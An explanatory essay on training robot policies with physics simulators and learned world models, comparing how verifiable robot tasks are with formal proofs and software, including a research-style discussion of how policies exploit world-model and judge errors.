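In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), the roboticist Kyle Vedder argues that robots will follow the path of language models. Those models first learned by imitating text, then became reliable through reinforcement learning, which now takes up most of their training computation. Robot policies are still at the imitation stage. Developers improve them by having people correct the robot while it works, and Vedder thinks doing this for every new task is untenable.

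Vedder is highly confident that "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real" will be the winning approach. Developers would build a simulation of a real scene, train the policy in it by reinforcement learning, and then run the policy on the physical robot. "Traditional" means that the simulator uses physical equations rather than a neural network that predicts video.

Training robots requires a simulator partly because nobody can save the state of a real kitchen and try a thousand continuations from it, as a computer can with a language model's half-finished proof. The main weakness of this plan is that a simulated kitchen only approximates the real one, whereas a Python program runs by the same rules in training and in use.

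World Labs, which develops and stands to profit from such technology, has published the most ambitious results. In July 2026 it acquired the robotics simulation company SceniX. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R)* (2026) describes recording the robot, its sensors, the objects and some demonstrations, then reconstructing them as a simulation. To check the reconstruction, the company runs the same movements on the real robot and in the simulation and compares the results. It then varies the lighting, clutter, physics and object positions to produce thousands of versions for training.

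World Labs reports that policies trained this way, with "zero real-world training data", worked on several kinds of robots. The robot ran for an hour without help on each of four tasks: routing a power cord around a refrigerator, plugging in cables, moving test tubes and picking single pencils out of a pile. The cable results count against Lee's view that such objects are too hard to simulate for training. However, the claim about training data applies only to the policy, because the simulation depended on real recordings and demonstrations.

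An hour without failure is also less than a factory needs. If each attempt took 30 seconds, the robot would have succeeded 120 times in a row, which is enough to show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than about 2.5 percent of the time. Humanoid is aiming for a failure rate of 0.1 percent.

World Labs tested each version of a policy for passing a cube from one robot hand to the other 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on a real robot. It reports that the simulation ranked the versions correctly and that they failed in similar places in both settings. The company doesn't expect simulated success rates to match real ones exactly. It wants to use simulation to discard weak versions early, so that only the most promising ones take up time on real robots.

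### The work of building a simulator

The main practical objection is that accurate simulators take so much work to build. In *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), the roboticist Eric Jang recalls that he once avoided simulation for this reason. A researcher can buy a Rubik's Cube for a real robot to practice with, but simulating one that twists realistically may take several weeks. Li and colleagues likewise spent the most effort on objects with moving parts, such as a cabinet with drawers.

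Suppose a realistic simulated scene takes two weeks, or 80 working hours, to build. In that time, a real arm could make about 3,500 attempts at 44 an hour. Physical Intelligence's laundry policy passed 90 percent success after 300 attempts, so for a policy that already works fairly well, practicing on the robot may be quicker than building the scene. Building a simulator is worth the time when training needs millions of attempts, when failures are dangerous or when many policies can use the same scene.

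Jang changed his mind after three years of working mostly with real robots. Building a simulator takes a lot of work, but once a robot could do many things, testing all of them in many settings without one took too long.

AI may reduce this work. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ken Goldberg's research group gave a leading AI model a physics engine and a short video of a robot using a sponge to clean ink from a metal bar. The model built a simulation of the scene, which coding agents used to improve the robot's program before running it on the real robot. In one trial the robot pushed the bar over because the video didn't show how heavy it was. A person could have weighed the bar in a few seconds, so a system might avoid such failures if it could identify which properties the video doesn't show and request them.

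Other projects automatically build scenes for testing many policies. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) convert real scenes into simulated ones, but they could compare the results with reality on only one task. Such automation can produce simulations much faster than anyone can validate them.

AI can also write rewards. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward programs for 29 simulated tasks and revise them after seeing how policies trained with them performed. GPT-4's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 percent of the tasks. People still supplied the measure of success for each task. In the cup example, GPT-4 would write the progress reward, but people would define what counts as the cup being on the shelf.

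Testing a fix on hardware can take much longer than developing it with AI. Lorica reports that AI agents at the warehouse robotics company Ambi Robotics took about ten hours to analyze 500 events from working robots and develop three possible fixes. Ambi then tested the fixes for ten days on robots in customers' warehouses. Two slowed the robots down, but the third raised output by 4.2 packages an hour, and the company installed it on 30 percent of its American fleet.

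## Can learned world models stand in for reality?

A world model is a neural network that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. A physics simulator needs someone to describe each object in numbers, whereas a world model learns from recordings. In principle, a developer could start one from a few photographs of a kitchen. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Early AI researchers built such models by hand, but the models failed in realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they can learn a model from data.

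### Predicting a second or two at a time

Many robot world models start out as video generators, which have learned from huge numbers of videos what usually happens next, but not what a particular motor command does. Developers therefore train them further on robot recordings, which pair camera images with the commands the robot was following. The network predicts the images that follow from some earlier images and the next few commands. Training adjusts its weights to bring these predictions closer to what the cameras recorded.

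Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, a project of Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA and several universities, trained a world model on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table. It runs in a loop:

1. Encoding: the network turns the current images from three cameras into a compact set of numbers.
2. Action: the policy receives the same images and proposes its next movements, of which the loop uses the first 1.6 seconds.
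3. Prediction: the network generates the images that should follow from those movements.
4. Repetition: the policy receives the generated images as if they came from real cameras, and proposes its next movements.

No robot moves, so nobody has to reset the table. But each pass takes 2.3 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, so a 20-second attempt takes about 30 seconds, not counting the policy's own computation. One processor could run about 120 attempts an hour, compared with 44 for the real arm in the toy example and about 420 for the camera-based physics simulation described earlier. Other physics simulators are far faster still. Speed also varies widely between video models. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *RISE* that one advanced model took more than ten minutes to predict 25 moments from several cameras, while the one they built on took less than two seconds.

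### Three uses, and the need for a judge

Developers use world models to rank policies, to train a policy on imagined attempts, and to test a plan before acting on it. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the last use, in an agent that uses websites. One language model proposes several actions, such as clicking different links. A world model predicts how the page would change after each one, and another language model scores the predicted pages against the user's goal. The agent then takes the action with the highest score.

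All three uses need a way to judge success, because a world model predicts what will happen but not whether the task was done. A person or a trained model has to look at the generated video and decide whether the cup is on the shelf, since the video contains only pixels and not the recorded position that a physics simulator would provide.

If both the world model and the judge make mistakes, the combination is less accurate than either. Suppose the world model shows 10 percent of real failures as successes and 10 percent of real successes as failures. By the earlier measure, its J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose the judge misreads 5 percent of successful videos and 5 percent of failed ones, which gives it a J of 0.9. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a reward is

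- after a real success: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86
- after a real failure: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The J of the combination is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, which is 0.8 × 0.9.

机器之心's *给机器人一个会预测未来的Critic，VLA强化学习直接起飞* (2026) describes how a bad judge can mislead a real robot. When a robot wipes a stove, a single image looks much the same whether the arm is scrubbing the surface or stuck against it. Judges given only one image tended to learn that being near the surface was good, so the robot repeatedly pressed against it. Giving the judge more images sometimes made it worse. It improved reliably only when it also had to predict what would happen next.

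Yang and colleagues keep the predictor and the judge separate. In a July 2026 workshop talk, Li Chen, one of RISE's developers, explained that this lets people tell whether a bad decision came from a wrong prediction or from misjudging a correct one.

### Ranking policies by predicted video

Google DeepMind tested this use on a large scale. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) trained the company's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings and used it to test eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy. The tests covered five tasks for a two-armed robot, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged the eight-second generated videos, and the researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials across all their experiments. The world model ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success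 rates were too low, but they rose almost linearly with the real rates.

Choromanski and colleagues then edited the starting images to add a colored cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these kinds of changes was 0.86. The world model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most. The videos also showed why, with the robot reaching for a more familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

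World models are especially useful for tests that would be dangerous on a real robot. In one generated video, the policy received the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers repeated both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved as predicted.

Tseng and colleagues tested seven versions of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 from 36 or 37 starting positions each, about 255 real attempts in all. They ran the same starting positions in the world model, and people scored all the videos without knowing which were real. The correlation between the real and world-model results was 0.929, and the MMRV, which measures ranking mistakes, was 0.119.

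The correlation of 0.929 overstates how well the world model distinguishes policies. Each policy has three scores, for going to the right object, lifting it and putting it in the right place, and the correlation covers all 21 scores together. Real robots went to the right object about 80 percent of the time on average but placed it correctly only 23 percent of the time. An evaluator that gave every policy the average for each type of score would have a correlation of about 0.76. The world model clearly did better, but the difference between 0.76 and 0.929 is a better measure of its ability to tell policies apart than 0.929 alone.

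It also did worse on an unfamiliar task. Four of the policies put utensils in one bin and trash in another, as in the training recordings, and the correlation for them was 0.984. For the other three, which had to put each in the other bin, the correlation fell to 0.870 and the MMRV rose from 0.022 to 0.171, although the objects and the table were the same.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.983 for six policies with 90 sessions each, with GPT-5 judging the videos. However, its world model received only the first images and the commands each policy had issued, so the policies never had to react to generated images. This makes the test easier. The commands may also reveal the result, since an arm that goes back for a second grasp has probably missed the first.

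World models often make weak policies look better than they are. *ProWorld* (2026) fitted a line to its results for 12 pairs of policies and tasks:

predicted success = 0.76 × real success + 18.4 points.

A policy that always failed would therefore appear to succeed 18 percent of the time, while one that really succeeded 90 percent of the time would appear to succeed about 87 percent of the time. Adding recordings of failures to the training data reduced the 18 percent to 10.5 percent. *DreamTrue* (2026) found the same bias when it compared world models with a physics simulator. After a failed grasp, the older models often showed the robot completing the task anyway.

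The training data contains few failures, which helps explain this. Li Chen gave an example from driving. Most recordings come from careful drivers, so a world model trained on them may show an ordinary, safe drive even when given a dangerous steering command.

A good correlation in one test may not carry over to another. The world model Ctrl-World had a correlation of 0.87 on Tseng and colleagues' familiar task but only 0.33 in *ProWorld*'s tests. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that gets into new situations.

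*WorldFailBench* (2026) also points out that a world model can match a robot's real success rate without predicting the right failures. The real robot might drop the cup in half its attempts while the simulated one fails to reach it in half, and a developer relying on the simulation would fix the wrong problem. Tseng and colleagues therefore checked whether each generated attempt failed at the same stage as the real one. Their model matched the stage of failure more often than the three others they tested.

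### Training on imagined attempts

RISE trains a policy to sort bricks from a moving conveyor, pack a backpack and close a box. Its world model predicts about 1.7 seconds of video, and a value model scores the images for progress, much like Physical Intelligence's value function. A movement's advantage is the average value of the predicted images minus the value of the current one, so it is negative if the prediction shows a brick going into the wrong box. Because the value model scores progress, the world model doesn't have to predict the whole task.

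Yang and colleagues tested each version of the policy on a real robot, with 20 trials per task:

| Task | Demonstrations only | With recorded attempts | With imagined attempts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bricks | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Packing a backpack | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| Closing a box | 35% | 60% | 95% |

The middle column shows results from the method Physical Intelligence developed for folding laundry and assembling boxes, applied to the same recordings. It is the fairer baseline for judging what imagination added, and the gains over it are 35 to 45 percentage points. Even with only 20 trials per task, chance is unlikely to explain such large gains on all three tasks.

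RISE still needs a lot of real data. For brick sorting alone, Yang and colleagues collected 3,063 demonstrations and 610 attempts by the policy. They also had to keep mixing real data into the training. In one set of experiments, the policy completed the brick-sorting task 50 percent of the time when 60 percent of its training data was real, but only 5 percent of the time when 10 percent was real. RISE replaced much of the physical practice with computation. Preparing the world model took about seven days on 16 graphics processors, then three more days on eight processors for each task.

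In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four real-robot tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 percent. The gains ranged from 5 percentage points on a task the robot had nearly mastered to 50 on one involving a cup.

A poor world model may not help at all. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) trained the same starting policies with two world models, one of which followed the robot's commands more faithfully. Training with the more faithful model improved the policy on all four real-robot tasks, while training with the other brought no gain or a decline on packing boxes and collecting pens. The final success rates differed by 12 to 24 percentage points. With 25 trials per result, this is a difference of only three to six successes, so its size on any one task is uncertain.

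### How small errors add up

Each prediction in the loop starts from the one before it. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that 100 steps are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The table gives the chance for other lengths and accuracies.

| Accuracy of each step | 2 steps | 13 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 98% | 88% | 37% |
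| 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 90% |

RISE predicts at most two steps in a row. Predicting one of Tseng and colleagues' 20-second attempts would take about 13 steps of 1.6 seconds each, and predicting ten minutes of box assembly would take 375. A model that was 99 percent accurate on each step would get all 375 steps right only about 2 percent of the time.

Real errors vary in how much they matter. A misplaced shadow may make no difference, but if the cup a robot is reaching for disappears, everything the model predicts after that is wrong. In one of Google DeepMind's videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Errors also tend to cause more errors, because a distorted scene is unlike the training data.

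A policy can sometimes compensate for small errors in the generated images. If the arm drifts left in them, the policy can correct by moving it right. On the familiar table-clearing task, Tseng and colleagues found a slightly higher correlation when the policy reacted to the generated images (0.984) than when the world model followed a fixed list of recorded commands (0.959).

### How a policy exploits the model's mistakes

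Errors do more harm in training than in ranking, because training searches for whatever earns a high score. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup in two ways. Gripping the handle works 70 percent of the time, and the world model predicts this correctly. Snatching at the rim works only 20 percent of the time, but the world model shows 80 percent of the failed snatches as successes. In the model, snatching therefore succeeds

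0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 84 percent of the time.

Training will favor snatching. The predicted success rate rises from 70 to 84 percent while the real one falls from 70 to 20.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation similarly, as a case where one policy scores higher than another in the world model but lower in reality. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also derives a "safe horizon", a prediction length within which a weaker guarantee against exploitation holds.

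*WoVR* (2026) shows how this happens with robots. When an imagined attempt starts at the beginning of a task, early errors can grow until the video shows a success that would not happen in reality, and the policy then learns to produce more of these false successes. *WoVR* starts some imagined attempts close to the critical moment, especially in situations where the current policy has failed, so the world model has to predict only the next few movements, such as closing the gripper. But short predictions often end before the task is finished, so a system that relies on them needs a judge that can recognize progress as well as success.

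Another remedy is to estimate when a prediction has become unreliable. Tseng and colleagues also trained their network to infer the robot's commands from a video. If the policy told the arm to move 5 centimeters but the network infers a movement of 2 from the generated video, the prediction has probably gone wrong. The system stops the attempt when the average difference between commanded and inferred movements becomes too large. Without this rule, the overall correlation fell from 0.929 to 0.871. The rule checks only the robot's movements, though, so it could miss a cup that vanishes while the arm moves correctly.

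Fresh real data can correct mistakes that the other methods miss. As a policy improves, it tries movements that aren't in the original recordings, and the world model has to learn their effects. *WoVR+* (2026) describes earlier systems that alternate between improving the policy and updating the world model. In *WorldSample* (2026), a robot practices in the real world while a world model generates additional training data from each attempt. This approach averaged 82 percent success on five tasks, compared with 56 percent for an established method that uses only real practice. On two of the tasks, the policy reached 95 percent success with a third to a half fewer real movements. Training the world model on human demonstrations alone helped little, because people demonstrate only a narrow range of movements.

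### Checking predictions against recordings

A program can easily check a world model's predictions by comparing them with what the cameras recorded. Wu and colleagues used this to apply RLVR to world models, rewarding each prediction according to how closely it matches the recorded outcome.

The first test used text games, where a small language model had to predict the state of the game after an action. The share of completely correct predictions rose from 33 to 57 percent, and to 63 percent with a reward designed for the task. Most of the improvement came from actions that changed nothing. When an action changed the game, accuracy rose only from 24 to 34 percent, while GPT-4 reached 52 percent.

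Before RLVR, the model repeated itself instead of showing movement in 49 percent of its longer robot video predictions. A few hundred RLVR training steps reduced that to 10 percent. The improved model also estimated the real success rates of four drawer-opening and drawer-closing policies more accurately than the SIMPLER physics simulator did. People judged those videos because the model that Wu and colleagues had hoped to use for this was unreliable.

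Better predictions don't always lead to much better decisions. For the website agent, RLVR raised the world model's score for predicting page changes from 50 to 65 percent, but the agent's success rate rose only from 12.1 to 14.3 percent.

A world model's image can closely match the real one in pixels and still show the wrong outcome. An image of a gripper holding a cup is almost identical to one of a gripper that has missed it by a few millimeters. *Physical Canvas* (2026) addresses this by adding touch sensors and training the world model to match real task outcomes as well as real images. Training on outcomes raised the average correlation with real success on four tasks from 0.602 to 0.885.

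A recording also shows only what followed from the movement the robot made. If the policy proposes a different movement from the same position, there is no recorded outcome to compare with the world model's prediction until a real robot tries that movement.

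## Is a robot's task more verifiable than a theorem?

The claim that robot tasks are more verifiable than theorem proving has no standard statement, but some people defend parts of it. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, comes closest to making it in Patel's interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. He says that someone who gets a wrong answer from an AI assistant may never find out, but when a robot makes a small mistake folding a T-shirt, "it's pretty obvious", and the robot can do better next time. Levine isn't talking about theorems, though, and he doesn't see a "profound reason" why robotics should be very different from language models.

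Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *No Free Checker*, which reviews about 150 verifiers for robots. They write that physical tasks have no criteria as clear and easy to apply as those for mathematics and code.

Six premises together make the case for the claim:

1. People can see a physical result.
2. Judging it takes no training.
3. A partly successful attempt can earn partial credit.
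4. Nobody has to translate the task into a formal language.
5. Nobody can fake a physical result, because a cup with nothing under it falls.
6. Simulation lets robots make attempts at little cost.

### Seeing the result

Anyone can see that a cup is on a shelf without knowing how it got there, whereas the reader of a prose proof has to follow every step. But cameras and other sensors miss things. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that physical evidence may be partial or delayed, and that a verifier may depend on the same evidence as the robot it judges. Suppose a plate hides a glass from the robot's camera in 5 percent of attempts, and the robot then knocks the glass over. A check that uses the same camera misses all of those accidents. A second camera with an independent 5 percent chance of a blocked view would miss one in 20 of them, or one accident per 400 attempts.

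An automatic judge can also return no verdict. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes one that evaluates robot videos. In one video, the robot was supposed to move a box with one arm and keep the other arm still. The judge detected no sign that the box had moved but could not determine whether the other arm had stayed still, so it marked the result as unfit for training.

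Training can tolerate some mistakes by the verifier, as long as it rewards successes more often than failures. Wan and colleagues cite HIL-SERL, a method in which a person watches a real robot practice and takes over when necessary. It reached near-perfect success on precise tasks within a few hours. Noisy sensors are therefore less of a problem for training a robot than for deciding whether to trust it.

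People who see only selected attempts can still be misled. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts. A robot that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Selection does no harm in mathematics, because one correct proof is enough to establish a theorem, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

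### Who gets to judge

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes challenges from the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as using a key to open a door and hanging up a buttoned shirt. Almost anyone could judge whether a robot had done these, while few people can judge a proof of a new theorem. Software can be just as easy to judge as these robot tasks. Wei notes that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working.

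Sometimes the result doesn't show whether the robot followed the rules. In one of the challenges, Physical Intelligence had its robot peel an orange with a tool because its gripper could not peel it alone. The company did not count this as a success because using the tool broke the rules, but someone who saw only the peeled orange would probably have counted it.

Vague goals are a bigger problem. Myers, in *AI experts establish the “North Star” for the domestic robotics field*, asks what "success" would look like for household robots. "Tidy the living room" might mean clearing the floor to one person and arranging the books by height to another. The automatic judge described above, "without adding requirements for tidiness or motion style", gave full marks to a robot that swept a carton and some peel into a dustpan. The score was correct for the instruction, but the floor's owner might have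 wanted more.

The people who live in a home can settle what "tidy" means there without defining it, by comparing two tidied rooms and choosing the one they prefer. Such comparisons can train a reward model, as they did for language models. But the model learns the preferences of the people who made them, and another household may have different ones, so this doesn't meet Wei's first criterion, that everyone agrees on what a good solution is.

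Newman calls a related obstacle "understanding the assignment". A household robot needs information about where the supplies are and how its owner likes meals cooked. A nursing-home robot would have to tell whether a hitch in a resident's stride is normal or a sign of an imminent stumble. A stranger watching a video of the robot would also lack this information, so judging some physical tasks takes knowledge of the place and the people in it, even if it takes no training.

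### Credit for half a job

A robot that has loaded 18 of 20 dishes has done most of the work, while a proof with two missing steps earns nothing from Lean. Physical measurements can also grade attempts finely. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that the gripper must close within 0.25 meters of the table. The score is

margin = 0.25 − height at which the gripper closes.

Closing at 0.1 meters scores +0.15, and closing at 0.3 meters scores −0.05, so the score shows whether the robot followed the rule and by what margin. People can also grade progress. In reward sketching, a person watches a recording and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show how close the robot is to finishing. A model trained on a small set of these curves can score a much larger set of recordings.

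But a policy may learn to get partial credit without finishing the job, especially from a trained judge. Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark that measures how easily robot policies can exploit different trained judges. They propose using other judges, not involved in the training, to score the policy before and after it. Suppose the training judge's score rises from 60 to 90, while the average score from the other judges rises from 58 to 70. That 12-point rise confirms 40 percent of the apparent 30-point improvement.

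Mathematics has a partial substitute for graded results. Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems gives a continuous score. That score helps a developer compare two provers, but it doesn't help a prover that has failed every attempt at one lemma. A robot's task therefore has a real advantage in graded feedback over a proof checked by a kernel.

### Doing without a formal language

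Translating a proof into formal language used to take a lot of work. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* quotes a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a work-week. At that rate, Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have taken well over two years, even if it had been as easy to formalize as a textbook. Specifying a robot's task can be much easier, since a person who wants a cup on a shelf can just point.

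AI has weakened this premise by making formalization much faster. For example, the formalization of the finite simple groups took 24 days. Formalization also has an advantage over pointing, because a checked proof covers every case and a video covers only one attempt.

KeYmaera's *Case Study* describes formal proofs that robots move safely on the ground even when their sensors are uncertain and their motors don't respond exactly as commanded. The proofs also show that the safety rules leave the robots enough freedom to reach their destinations. But the proofs apply to a mathematical model of the robot, which someone has to write in a formal language, so they don't support the premise that robots don't need a formal language.

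A proof also doesn't settle whether a robot is safe in practice. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) identifies the central open gap in checking robots' plans as the difference between meeting a specification and being safe. Wan and colleagues describe a safety filter whose proof holds for an exact mathematical function, but the robot uses a neural network that approximates that function. Their experiments left out the extra step needed to extend the guarantee to the network.

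A better defense is that household tasks rarely require certainty, whereas a proof is invalid if even one step is false. A robot that misplaces one cup in a thousand is still useful.

### Damage that appears later

Physical results have one advantage over written proofs and software tests, because a robot can hold up a cup only by counteracting gravity. An error in a published proof stood for 40 years because readers found the proof convincing, and a program can pass its tests through a loophole.

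The physical outcome of a robot's work can take time to appear, and it doesn't identify which action caused it. Suppose a robot fixes a shelf to a wall with screws that are too short. The shelf holds a cup during the check but falls a month later. By then the policy has already received its reward, and the developer has to work out which of the robot's many movements caused the failure.

Developers can prevent some late failures by checking for known causes before the robot starts. For example, once they know that short screws fail, they can measure the screws first. But a robot in a new home may fail for reasons they haven't seen before. Epoch AI writes that most demonstrations show robots trained for specific tasks in specific settings, and that nobody should assume their skills transfer to other settings unless a test shows it.

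Safety also needs its own check, because a robot might put every cup on the shelf but swing its elbow past a child's face each time. According to Wan and colleagues, benchmarks that measure safety separately from success consistently show that policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

Levine replies that many household mistakes are tolerable. Parents would let a child wash dishes without constant supervision, even though some might break, but they wouldn't let the child learn to drive that way. A robot can likewise learn from mistakes that it can correct. For more dangerous mistakes, developers can add a safety system that works whatever the policy does. Wan and colleagues describe one that allows a movement only if the arm could stop completely before a nearby person could come within its range. They trained a policy with it in simulation, using recorded human movements, and the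 policy learned better because collisions no longer cut its attempts short. Such a system would help in an unfamiliar home, but it wouldn't stop a robot from leaving a towel on a hot stove.

### The cost of an attempt

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in August 2026 that robots lack the instant rewards available for code. Johnson-Roberson makes the related point in Vanderbilt's *Dean Matthew Johnson-Roberson on the Automated Podcast* (2026) that robotics still has no equivalent of the simple learning objective that helped language models improve so quickly.

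Selvaraj and Kuosmanen (2026) write in *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed* that getting results from real robots takes days or weeks after developers produce a new version of a policy, because someone has to run each attempt and reset the scene. The robots also break down. If a robot has 300 parts, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working on a given day, all of them work on only about 74 percent of days. A replacement motor may take two weeks to arrive. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen are building a fleet of robots for other teams to use, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but their description matches what other roboticists report.

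Some of these burdens are shrinking. Humanoid runs reinforcement learning on real robots around the clock, and Wan and colleagues cite AutoEval, which tests policies on real robots for 24 hours without an attendant. But an unattended robot arm still makes only one attempt at a time.

Simulation saves much more time. O'Shei's *ToyBlocks brings controlled baselines to robot learning* (2026) reports that a simulation framework from the Allen Institute for AI runs at up to 24 times real time on one graphics processor, which would allow up to 1,440 one-minute attempts an hour. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes thousands of simulated robots practicing walking at once. Simulators can also give rewards instantly. Wan and colleagues describe SimpleVLA-RL, which uses a simulator's success check as its only reward. Starting from a single demonstration of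 each task, its policy became nearly perfect in simulation.

But the six premises don't all hold at once. Attempts are slow on a real robot. A simulator makes them fast, but it also lets a policy exploit errors in the simulated physics, which can't happen on a real robot. Someone also has to write the simulator's success test as a program. This is a translation into a formal language, and people who could judge the real room by eye may not be able to read the program. Defending the claim by switching between real and simulated robots therefore combines the advantages of two different tasks.

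Most of the obstacles on Newman's list make a task hard to do rather than hard to check. A human hand has roughly two dozen ways to bend and about 17,000 touch sensors, and no robot hand matches its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Robots also have trouble picking out objects in cluttered scenes, and must change their plans when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen. A perfect way to check the result wouldn't remove these obstacles, because a robot whose hand can't hold a screwdriver will fail every attempt to use one.

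### A lemma and a dishwasher

Suppose a model needs to prove that the sum of two even integers is even. In Lean, the lemma and a proof might look like this:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ) (ha : ∃ k : ℤ, a = 2 * k)
    (hb : ∃ m : ℤ, b = 2 * m) : ∃ n : ℤ, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm]; ring⟩
```

The theorem in the first two lines is that if a is twice some integer k, and b is twice some integer m, then a + b is twice some integer n. The proof takes k and m from the assumptions and uses k + m as n. The tactic `ring` then confirms that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). If the model had used k × m instead, Lean would have rejected the proof and shown the equation it could not prove.

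Suppose a robot has to move 20 dirty dishes from a sink to a dishwasher. Success might mean that every item is in a rack, the cups are face down, nothing blocks the spray arms, and nothing has broken. The owner may also want the wooden spoons and good knives kept out of the dishwasher.

*UI-Mate* (2026), a paper about agents that operate computers, requires at a minimum that any such check score the starting state 0 and a known good result 1. A check that counts the dishes in the machine meets this requirement, since it rejects a full sink and accepts a well-loaded dishwasher. But it would also accept 20 dishes piled on top of a spray arm. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage that tests whether the check follows the instruction.

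The table compares the two tasks using invented but plausible times. It assumes that a person could load the dishwasher in three minutes and, following Epoch AI, that a robot takes three to ten times as long.

| | Lemma in Lean | Dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | Two lines of code | A list that varies between homes |
| Making an attempt | Seconds of computing | 9 to 30 minutes |
| Checking it | 5 seconds | 10 seconds to look, 2 hours to wash |
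| Resetting | Nothing to do | 3 minutes, plus dirtying the dishes again |
| A nearly correct attempt | Rejected, with an error message | Usually worth something |
| What a pass establishes | The lemma holds for all integers | This load is good |

If a glance is enough to check the result, the robot can make two to five attempts an hour. If checking requires confirming that the dishes come out clean, each attempt includes a wash, and one dishwasher allows only about ten attempts a day. Lean could check 720 proofs an hour on one processor core, or about 69,000 on a 96-core machine.

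Loading the dishwasher can be scored with partial credit, but the score can be misleading. A robot that places each of 20 items correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would score 95 percent on average but load all 20 correctly only 36 percent of the time. A single large plate misplaced in front of the spray arm may also leave the other 19 dishes dirty.

The asymmetry of verification is also greater in mathematics, at least for hard theorems. Loading a dishwasher takes a person 18 times as long as checking it, and that ratio can't grow much because loading is always a short task. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, but a computer can now check a proof of it.

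Loading a dishwasher is easier to verify than a theorem in one respect. The owner can see at once that the robot has put the good knives in the machine, even if nobody thought to forbid it. An error in a formal statement is much harder to notice, as the faulty version of the twin prime conjecture showed.

### Five kinds of check compared

The next table extends the comparison to prose proofs, software and simulated robots. The scores are rough judgments for typical tasks, from 1 (poor for training) to 3 (good). They assume that the kernel checks formal proofs, an expert checks prose proofs, hidden tests check software, a person watches the real robot, and a program reads the positions of simulated objects.

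| Condition | Formal proof | Prose proof | Tested software | Real robot | Simulated robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fast to verify | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Scalable to verify | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Low noise | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Continuous reward | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cheap reset | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Small specification gap | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

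Everyone can agree on what counts as a proof of a formal statement. Mathematicians may disagree about how much detail a prose proof needs, and software maintainers often disagree about whether a patch is good enough. People agree on whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf but not on whether it has tidied a room, and simulating the room doesn't resolve that disagreement.

Wei's standard for fast verification is a few seconds. Lean checks an ordinary lemma that quickly, but experts can take months to check a long prose proof. Software tests may take seconds or much longer. A simulator can read a cup's position at once, but finding out whether a robot has left the dishes clean takes longer than a glance.

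Computers can run many kernels, test suites and simulators in parallel, whereas experts and human observers can each judge only a few attempts. Replacing these people with trained models would raise the scalability scores for prose proofs and real robots to 3, but would probably lower their scores for noise. Wan and colleagues found this trade-off throughout robotics, where judgments that are easier to obtain are less informative about the task.

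The noise scores measure how reliably the judge applies its own standard. Kernels and simulated checks almost always give the same result for the same attempt, and software tests usually do. But experts overlook errors in proofs, and a person watching a robot can't see behind the plates.

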